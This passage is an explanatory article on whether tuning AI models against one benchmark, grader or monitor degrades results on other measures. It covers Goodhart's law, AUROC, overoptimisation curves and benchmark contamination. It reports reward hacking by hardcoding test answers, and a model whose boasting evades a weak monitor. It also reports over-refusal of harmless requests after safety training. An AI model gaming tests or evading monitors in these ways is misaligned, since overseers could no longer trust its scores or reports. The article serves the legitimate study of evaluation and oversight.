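# Whether tuning AI systems against one evaluation or monitor degrades results on others

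## What is being tuned and what is being measured

Developers measure AI models by giving them math or programming problems, sending them requests they should refuse, running classifiers on their output to detect misconduct, and studying records of how people use them. When a model does badly on a test, the developer trains it further or picks a different version, then runs the test again. The question is how this affects the model's results on other measures. Those results may rise along with the targeted score, fall, or stay the same even though the model's behavior has changed.

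Suppose a company has a chat model that answers requests for bomb-making instructions. Its engineers collect 500 harmful prompts and train the model until its refusal rate on them rises from 60% to 99%. They then run three other checks. An honesty test measures whether the model will assert things it elsewhere treats as false. A set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux machine, tests whether it still helps. A *monitor*, here a second model that scores transcripts for signs of misconduct, reviews a sample of conversations. The engineers didn't train the model on any of these checks, but the results of all three may have changed. The model may now refuse the Linux question, and its new phrasing may make the monitor's scores less accurate, since the engineers calibrated the monitor on the old phrasing.

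A *channel* is any one way of measuring a system, such as a benchmark, a learned grader, a monitor, or plain observation in use. *Tuning* means changing or choosing a system to get a better score on a channel. A *held-out channel* is one that the developer keeps out of tuning to check the result. *Spillover* is a change on one channel caused by tuning on another. It can improve or worsen results. For example, a model that learns to refuse requests for help making bombs may also become more honest.

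Two channels can cover the same episode but measure different things. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes an AI system that writes "I will read each file individually" and then either does so or fetches all the files in one batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which had happened, but a log of the system's actions would show which. Training that rewards the sentence therefore does not directly reward the action. Observing a model in use is also a separate channel from testing it, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test (*evaluation awareness*).

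### How developers tune a model

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the later refinements under "post-training" and says that developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, often on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the answers the developer wants.

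In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces several answers to a task, a scoring rule assigns each one a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a learned grader, which is another model trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers chose a program because every training task allowed an unambiguous check and they did not want a learned grader's noise to dominate the reward signal.

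*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 post from the research group Aether, describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on coding tasks whose reward depended on a single public test. The model could pass by writing the expected answer into the code, which is *reward hacking*: getting a high score through a shortcut that does not do the intended task. The experimenters then subtracted a penalty proportional to the suspicion score a monitor gave the answer. With the penalty at full weight, and ignoring a small adjustment for length, a hack that passes the test with a suspicion score of 0.9 out of 1 receives a reward of 0.1. The same hack written so that its suspicion score is 0.2 receives 0.8. Because the reward calculation does not distinguish less suspicious hacks from honest code, training pushes the model toward both.

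Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Other models can read this text, so it can be monitored separately from the answer. Aether (2025) named the question of how far such reasoning can be monitored as a key problem for its research. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it processes text.

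A developer can tune a model to a channel in several ways. Gradient training is the most direct, because the channel's score is used to calculate updates to the model's parameters. Choosing training data is less direct. A developer who sees poor results on a medical benchmark and adds medical text has tuned to that benchmark, even if the new data contains none of its questions. A developer can also make twenty versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which involves no further training.

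The last route, choosing among saved versions of a model, is easy to overlook. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 8B that lacked its usual refusal behaviour, using a harmfulness probe as the training signal. Among the saved versions that retained at least 95% of the original model's general ability, the researchers kept the one with the lowest harmfulness score on 100 JailbreakBench prompts. That selection makes JailbreakBench a tuned channel, even though it supplied no training signal. The researchers then tested the chosen version on 40 new prompts from another set, ClearHarm, but the grading was not held out because they used StrongREJECT, the same scoring method as in selection.

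### Three meanings of "degrades"

People who report that tuning on one channel "degraded" another may mean any of three situations, all of which can occur in the refusal example.

| What happened | In the refusal example | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour got worse | The model refuses harmless requests that it used to answer | In the training |
| The behaviour is unchanged, but another score fell | The model gives the same honest answers in a new stock style, and the monitor marks them as suspicious | In the channel or its threshold |
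| Another score stayed high, but no longer tracks the behaviour | The model wraps harmful help in reassuring phrases, and the monitor passes it | In a different or repaired channel |

Experiments have shown each of them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models on coding tasks so that a monitor could make better use of their written reasoning. Monitor accuracy rose almost steadily and hacking generally declined. But the share of problems that the model truly solved collapsed in the runs without a particular statistical constraint, and in one other run. The behaviour itself got worse in those runs, but a team that tracked only monitor accuracy and the hacking rate would have recorded a success.

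One of Aether's runs shows the other two situations side by side. The experimenters penalised the model using a weak monitor, and the model responded by declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent, both when the code was correct and when it was a hack. Stronger monitors that weren't used in training began to rate the correct code as suspicious, although the boasting did not make that code any worse. A weak monitor that read only the model's final output, and that also wasn't used in training, came to rate the hacks as hardly suspicious at all.

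A model can score low even when it has improved. After the probe training described above, the researchers asked the Llama model for a tutorial on making a bomb, and it replied with a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as an especially tasty dish. The model rarely refused anything, so it would fail a test that counts refusals even though it would pass a test for harmful content. This matters because refusal counts are common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely on simple pass-or-fail proportions. They object that evaluators treat measures such as refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes, even though halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm.

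To tell the three situations apart, an evaluator needs a way to check the behaviour that does not rely on the evaluation or monitor in doubt. In coding experiments, a researcher can run the program against further tests. Honesty and good intentions often have no comparable check, which makes a change in a score much harder to interpret.

### Error rates and AUROC

A monitor usually gives each case a suspicion score and flags those above a chosen threshold for review. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

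The standard worked example comes from medicine. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives one reader's ratings of brain scans from 109 patients, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these patients, 51 had disease and 58 did not. If a hospital flags every scan rated 4 or 5, it catches 44 of the 51 diseased patients (86%) and wrongly flags 13 of the 58 healthy ones (22%). If it flags only the 5s, it catches 33 (65%) and wrongly flags 2 (3%).

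Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, but evaluators often want one number for the reader or monitor as a whole. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the resulting curve, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Hanley and McNeil explained that this area is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader 1. In the example, the 51 diseased and 58 healthy patients form 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient has the higher rating in 2,642 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893.

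Suppose the reader turns lenient and marks every scan one grade lower, adding a grade 0 at the bottom. The scans keep their order, so the AUROC is still 0.893. But a hospital that still flags scans at grade 4 or above now catches 33 diseased patients instead of 44. *Evasion* is when tuning has this effect on a monitor, so that bad behaviour looks less suspicious and falls below a threshold set earlier. A new threshold fixes the problem if someone notices it. *Degradation* is the loss of the ability to tell bad behaviour from good at any threshold, and it lowers the AUROC.

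A monitor's performance can also degrade without the model evading it. In Aether's run with the boastful model, the AUROC of the strong monitor that read both reasoning and output dropped from 0.996 to 0.810. The monitor still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it increasingly rated correct code as suspicious too. Papers define evasion differently, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses "monitor evasion" for any case in which a model learns to respond in ways that lower a monitor's accuracy.

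An AUROC also depends on the cases used to measure it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic induced models to lie in 12 different settings and then trained the same models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out. A monitor's published AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a model whose behavior has since been changed by tuning.

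### Goodhart's law

Most writing on this subject draws on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is useful while its scores track the underlying ability, and that link weakens when developers train on the test items, report results selectively, or tune toward raters' tastes.

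Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four ways in which the link between a goal and its proxy, the stand-in that one can actually measure, may fail:

- *Regressional*: a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects for lucky noise, and the winners turn out worse than their scores suggest.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where the relationship seen among ordinary cases may no longer hold.
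- *Causal*: an intervention meant to raise the proxy changes the causal connection between the proxy and the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind of Goodhart's law with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about regressional effects at all, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The first objection has some force. Candidates chosen on a noisy measure tend to be worse than their scores suggest, which is an ordinary statistical effect, and they may still be better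 than candidates picked at random.

Manheim and Garrabrant's most instructive example for held-out channels is a causal one. Pupils' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because general test-taking skill helps on both. A teacher then drills the class in that skill. The remaining correlation depends on other factors and is likely to be lower than before, which makes the second test a poorer guide to the first. The pupils need not be any worse off, but further drilling may achieve less or even do harm.

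Goodhart's law does not imply that tuning against a proxy always backfires. Some proxies allow a great deal of tuning before the quality they stand for stops improving. Tuning past that point is called *overoptimisation*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selecting for a high proxy score continues to improve the goal. A grader that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore tolerate heavy tuning better than one that is nearly always right but gives top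 marks to any answer containing a certain phrase.

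## Why a gain on one score changes other scores

When a developer selects the best of many candidate models by one score, other scores usually change too. A simple statistical model explains most of this, and it also shows that a second score provides little evidence about whether the selected models are really better.

### Two scores for one quality

Suppose a developer has thousands of candidates, which may be versions of a model or answers from a single model. Each has a true quality V that nobody observes directly. Two channels measure it with error:

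X1 = V + E1

X2 = V + E2

V and the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, V has variance 1, and the errors are independent of V. The developer keeps the top 1% by X1 and never looks at X2, which makes X2 a held-out channel. The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that gain carries over to V and X2 depends on the errors.

If the errors are independent with variance 1, X1 has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414, so the winners' X1 averages 2.665 × 1.414 = 3.77. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that gain, and V rises by 1.88. X2, the held-out channel, also rises by 1.88, matching the real gain, because its errors did not affect the selection.

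If the two channels make identical errors, as two graders trained on the same ratings might nearly do, X2 equals X1 and also rises by 3.77, while V still rises by only 1.88. The second score agrees with the first but gives the developer no additional information.

Finally, let each error have variance 4, with a correlation of −0.5 between them, as might happen if one grader favours long answers and the other short ones. X1 has variance 5 and rises by 5.96. V rises by 1.19, but X2 falls by 1.19. The selected candidates are better than the average candidate but score lower on X2, the held-out channel, so a falling second score doesn't prove harm.

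| Errors | Rise in X1 | Change in true quality V | Change in X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 | 3.77 | +1.88 | +1.88 |
| Identical, variance 1 | 3.77 | +1.88 | +3.77 |
| Variance 4, correlation −0.5 | 5.96 | +1.19 | −1.19 |

Every row of the table follows from one coefficient, s = cov(X1, X2)/var(X1), where the covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. X2 equals s × X1 plus a remainder R, which has no covariance with X1 because cov(R, X1) = cov(X2, X1) − s × var(X1) = 0. For quantities that jointly follow bell curves, zero covariance means independence, so selecting on X1 doesn't change the average of R. The average of X2 therefore changes by s times the change in the average of X1. In the last row, the covariance is 1 − 2 = −1 and the variance is 5, so a rise of 5.96 in X1 changes X2 by −1/5 × 5.96 = −1.19.

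The same argument with V in place of X2 gives a coefficient of 1/var(X1). Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive this result for a learned grader with independent noise in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They interpret it to mean that optimisation effort is divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

Because the errors are unrelated to V, cov(X1, X2) equals 1 + cov(E1, E2), and the change in X2 is the change in V multiplied by that amount. The held-out channel is accurate when the errors are uncorrelated, exaggerates the gain when they are positively correlated, and moves in the opposite direction from V when their covariance is below −1. A developer can calculate cov(X1, X2) from the candidates' scores but can't tell how much of it comes from real quality and how much from shared errors. The same ambiguity affects any measured correlation between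 two safety tests.

It is optimistic to assume that errors are unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If c is the covariance between V and E1, V's coefficient in their result is (1 + c)/(1 + var(E1) + 2c), which is again a covariance divided by a variance. They assume that V varies more than E1, which keeps the coefficient positive. When E1 varies more, the coefficient can be negative. Suppose a grader rewards a confident tone and the most confident answers tend to be the worst, so that E1 has variance 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with V. Then c = −1.5 and the coefficient is −0.5/2 = −0.25. Keeping the top 1% of answers by X1 raises average X1 by 3.77 and lowers average true quality by 0.94.

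Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme mistakes are more common than in a bell curve, can do much more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors fall on the lowest-quality candidates, and harder selection drives the goal to its minimum. In this case, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Whether the usual warning about heavy tails holds therefore depends on how the errors relate to quality as well as on how large they get.

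Selection also weakens the correlations among the candidates that survive it. In the example with independent errors, the correlation between X1 and V is 0.71 across all candidates and about 0.30 within the top 1%. The correlation between X1 and X2 drops from 0.50 to about 0.18. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, for bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates goes to zero as the threshold rises, even while the goal keeps improving. They call this "benign" Goodhart. A company that compares only its finalists has removed most of the variation that two benchmarks share, so it may wrongly conclude that they measure different things.

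### What selection leaves out

Selection chooses among existing candidates, so it can't produce a kind of error that none of them had, but training can. Suppose a grader gives top marks to any answer that ends by praising itself, and none of 10,000 sampled answers does so. This flaw contributes nothing to the measured variance of E1 or to its covariance with E2. If self-praise then appears during training, the model may learn to use it in every answer. X1 would rise sharply while V stayed the same. X2 would rise if the other grader had the same flaw, fall if that grader penalized self-praise, and otherwise not change.

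Aether's boastful model did roughly this. Correlations between the monitors on the original model's code could hardly have predicted how differently the boasting would affect each monitor.

Gao and colleagues give the more ordinary example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data used to train a grader, the grader learns that longer is better without limit. Training a model against that grader then pushes its answers towards lengths at which the rule no longer holds. They report that in other experiments they had a problem with models giving very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

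How far a method moves the model from its starting point therefore matters. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and a grader keeps the highest-scoring one, so every answer is one the original model could plausibly have written. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced, so the changes compound. Correlations measured before tuning are a reasonable guide to choosing among saved versions or sampled answers, but after reinforcement learning an evaluator needs to measure them again on the new model's output.

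### When tested and untested qualities compete

Economists have studied a setting that, unlike anything described so far, forces a trade-off between one quality and another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

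In the formal model, the worker divides effort among tasks and bears a private cost that depends on all the efforts together. The employer sees noisy signals of some tasks and pays a wage that is a linear function of those signals. Suppose the employer can measure basic skills exactly and higher-order thinking not at all. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

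B1 − B2 × C12/C22.

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C12 is how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other. C22 is how quickly the cost of additional effort on the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it.

Suppose both tasks are worth 1. If C12/C22 is 0.5, the tasks compete for the teacher's energy and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is 1, the best bonus is zero, even with perfect measurement. If the ratio is −0.5, teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, and the best bonus is 1.5, more than the measured task is worth by itself. The theory is often cited for the first two results, but it equally supports rewarding a measured task heavily when the unmeasured one benefits.

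Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result concerns a home-remodelling contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and that how burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on total effort. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the contractor to put all of their effort into punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed fee. The proof also assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide that effort as the client asks.

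These assumptions fit AI training only in part. A language model has no wage and no private cost of effort. Its parameters, training steps and words per answer are limited, but experiments are needed to show whether two qualities compete for them. Practice at proving theorems might well improve programming. The fixed fee has no good counterpart either, because the theory assumes that a contractor on a fixed fee follows the client's wishes, and an untuned model may not. The theory seems a better fit for the people who build the model. Engineers have limited hours and computing power, and if their managers reward them for one benchmark, they have a reason to neglect everything it doesn't measure.

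*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory directly to AI systems. From five axioms, including finite evaluation and finite resources, it derives that any optimised agent will under-invest in qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. It adds that hacking gets worse without bound as agents gain tools, because the number of qualities to check grows combinatorially while the effort put into evaluation grows at most linearly with the number of tools. The under-investment result depends heavily on the axiom of finite resources. Under-investment is relative to what full evaluation would have produced, so an untested quality can suffer from it and still end up higher than before training.

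*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but raising one uses up a shared resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. If the robot's optimisation settles at some final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a mentioned one, and score better, so the state would not be final.

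Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose that the measurements contain no noise, that no amount can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total value of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, it may pass through a state with all four amounts at 5, for a total of 20. It finishes with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, while the total value rises and then falls below its starting point.

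Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, whichever algorithm is used.

Like the contractor result, these theorems depend on a trade-off that AI training may not involve. They describe optimisation carried on until the resource limit binds. A model early in training is usually far from any such limit and can improve at several things at once, and developers stop tuning before reaching it. Some qualities also have a minimum, such as a refusal rate, which can't fall below zero. The theorems are a good reason to expect trouble from very heavy tuning, but they don't predict the result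 of any particular training run.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so that a gain on the proxy is a gain in total value. A developer who rejects any update that lowers a set of other scores is attempting this, but the rule protects only the qualities that those scores measure. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only while the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

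### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far tuning against a learned grader helps before it starts to hurt. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter model, which they called the gold grader. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tuned language models from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which served as a held-out channel.

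They measured the amount of tuning by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the tuned model and the original, a number that is zero when the two give every answer with the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the following curves fitted the gain in gold score:

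- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The α term describes the gain, and the β term describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5 and the gain is gone at d = 5, but reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per answer. Best-of-n can pass its peak in practice, but the number of samples needed makes it hard to go far beyond it. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. A long training run can cover such distances without anyone intending it.

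Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy graders had smaller β values, so tuning could go further before the model's quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from tuning than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning, a common safeguard, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers suspected this finding was sensitive to their settings.

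Under the two-score model with independent bell-curve errors, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises true quality, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that simple noise couldn't explain why true quality fell after the peak. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. But a proxy that omits some attributes of true quality also produces a rise and fall, so the shape of the curve doesn't identify the mechanism. Gao and colleagues noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had obtained very similar curves in toy settings.

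The "true" quality score in this experiment came from a learned grader with the same architecture as the proxies. The grader and the proxies may share mistakes that people would notice, in which case real quality peaks earlier than measured quality. The models were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

Retraining the grader between rounds of tuning can reduce overoptimisation, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a fixed distance d into k rounds, with a fresh grader for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. By this formula, going from one round to two adds 0.69 × βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29 × βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a model with 410 million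 parameters, again with a larger grader in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but remained after the fourth in every design they tested, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each new grader on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. The diminishing returns agree with the formula at least in direction, though the models were very small.

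The 2022 curves also do not establish how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further tuning would bring no further gain. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

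Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without label noise, the square root of log M fitted the peaks closely for every proxy size and far better than M or its square root. It fitted clearly better than log M for the two larger proxies, but the difference was negligible for the smallest (0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit). With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. They tested selection and reweighting of sampled answers but left human preferences and actual training of the model to future work. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the gain and doesn't predict the fall after the peak.

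Two theoretical papers address that fall for best-of-n and related methods. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version in which a higher score from the grader makes an answer more likely to be chosen but does not guarantee it. When the grader is imperfect, a limited selection strength gives the best balance between using the grader's information and amplifying its errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This allows for the familiar rise and fall, but also for a steady decline or a fall followed by a rise. A drop in quality under light selection therefore does not prove that stronger selection would make quality worse.

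## Tuning to one capability benchmark

A capability benchmark is a set of problems with known answers. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Suppose further training raises a model's GSM8K score from 70% to 85%. The model may have become better at arithmetic reasoning. It may have learned what GSM8K problems look like and how to format answers so the grading program accepts them. Or its training data may have contained the test problems and their answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

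These explanations predict different results on other tests:

| What the model learned | New problems in the same style | Same skill, unfamiliar format | Different skill, same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill | Score rises | Score rises | Rises only if the skills are related |
| The format | Score rises | Little change | Score rises |
| The test items | Little change | Little change | Little change |

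Most real gains have more than one source. Evaluators often check a benchmark by writing a *fresh twin*, a new set of problems that matches the old one in style and difficulty. A fresh twin reveals memorised items but not format learning, because whatever the model learned about the format also helps it on the twin.

### Fresh twins of old benchmarks

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a benchmark designed to match GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 passed all the checks.

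If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, every model would score lower on it, and the drop would look like contamination. The researchers therefore showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked them to find the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models that the researchers knew had not been trained on GSM8K data also scored about the same on both.

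Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on a new test matched to GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with memorisation, but the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). The leading models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new test but still solved more than half of its problems, so its GSM8K score exaggerated a skill it did have.

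The leading models of 2026 might not do as well. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared two recent models' scores on DeepSWE and MaxxBench. The research organisation Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 programming tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of those tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original 89 tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These gaps are larger than any found with GSM1k, but they are harder to interpret because a changed requirement may make a task more difficult. Qin and colleagues report no human solve rates, or results from a model that had not been exposed to the original tasks, that would rule this out.

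Qin and colleagues also found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro sometimes stated grading rules that its instructions did not contain. An automatic judge identified such rules on 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. A model that knows music theory might supply conventional ranges anyway. An earlier report they cite gives stronger evidence: the model kept applying a hidden rule after the testers had edited the task to contradict it.

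The most direct evidence of contamination comes from models that reproduce test items. Qin and colleagues gave four base models (pre-trained only) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue generating text after the answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with a typo from the original. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

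When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjusted averages assume that a model could not have solved any of the items it had memorised, but Phi-2's results on GSM1k suggest that contaminated models can often solve a good share of such items. ERNIE's real ability therefore probably lies between its two averages, and a more precise estimate would require testing it on new problems.

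Developers of the best-known commercial models don't release base models that outsiders could test this way. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used an indirect method, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess missing parts of test items. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that they were trained on some of the older items, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

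### Practising for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies score gains that a new benchmark with similar questions would not expose. Developers may include question-and-answer examples in pre-training, or choose a data mixture because models trained on it do well on benchmarks. The researchers call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had more of this training than others.

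Researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before retesting on GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on each test. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

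The researchers also created the lead artificially. They trained copies of the older models on the practice data, and the copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they then gave the originals and the copies the same further training on practice data, the difference almost disappeared.

To separate format learning from memorised items, the researchers used two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests discussed below) and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these tests by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. Memorised MMLU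 questions can't explain this lead, because the test questions were different and the lead depended on their format.

The case for format learning is weaker on GSM8K. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples teaches a model arithmetic reasoning as well as how to lay out an answer, so some of the 19-point lead may have come from better reasoning. A user who needs arithmetic done would benefit either way. But the lead doesn't show that newer models got more out of the same pre-training computation, although a reader might naturally take it that way.

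Testing a skill in an unfamiliar format can also reveal differences that standard tests miss. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six coding agents on problems in four obscure languages. The agents' scores varied far more in these languages than on a composite of mainstream coding benchmarks. Heavy practice on mainstream tests could produce this pattern, but so could a ceiling effect, in which the agents solve nearly all the mainstream problems and so can't differ by much.

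### Adding data from a chat leaderboard

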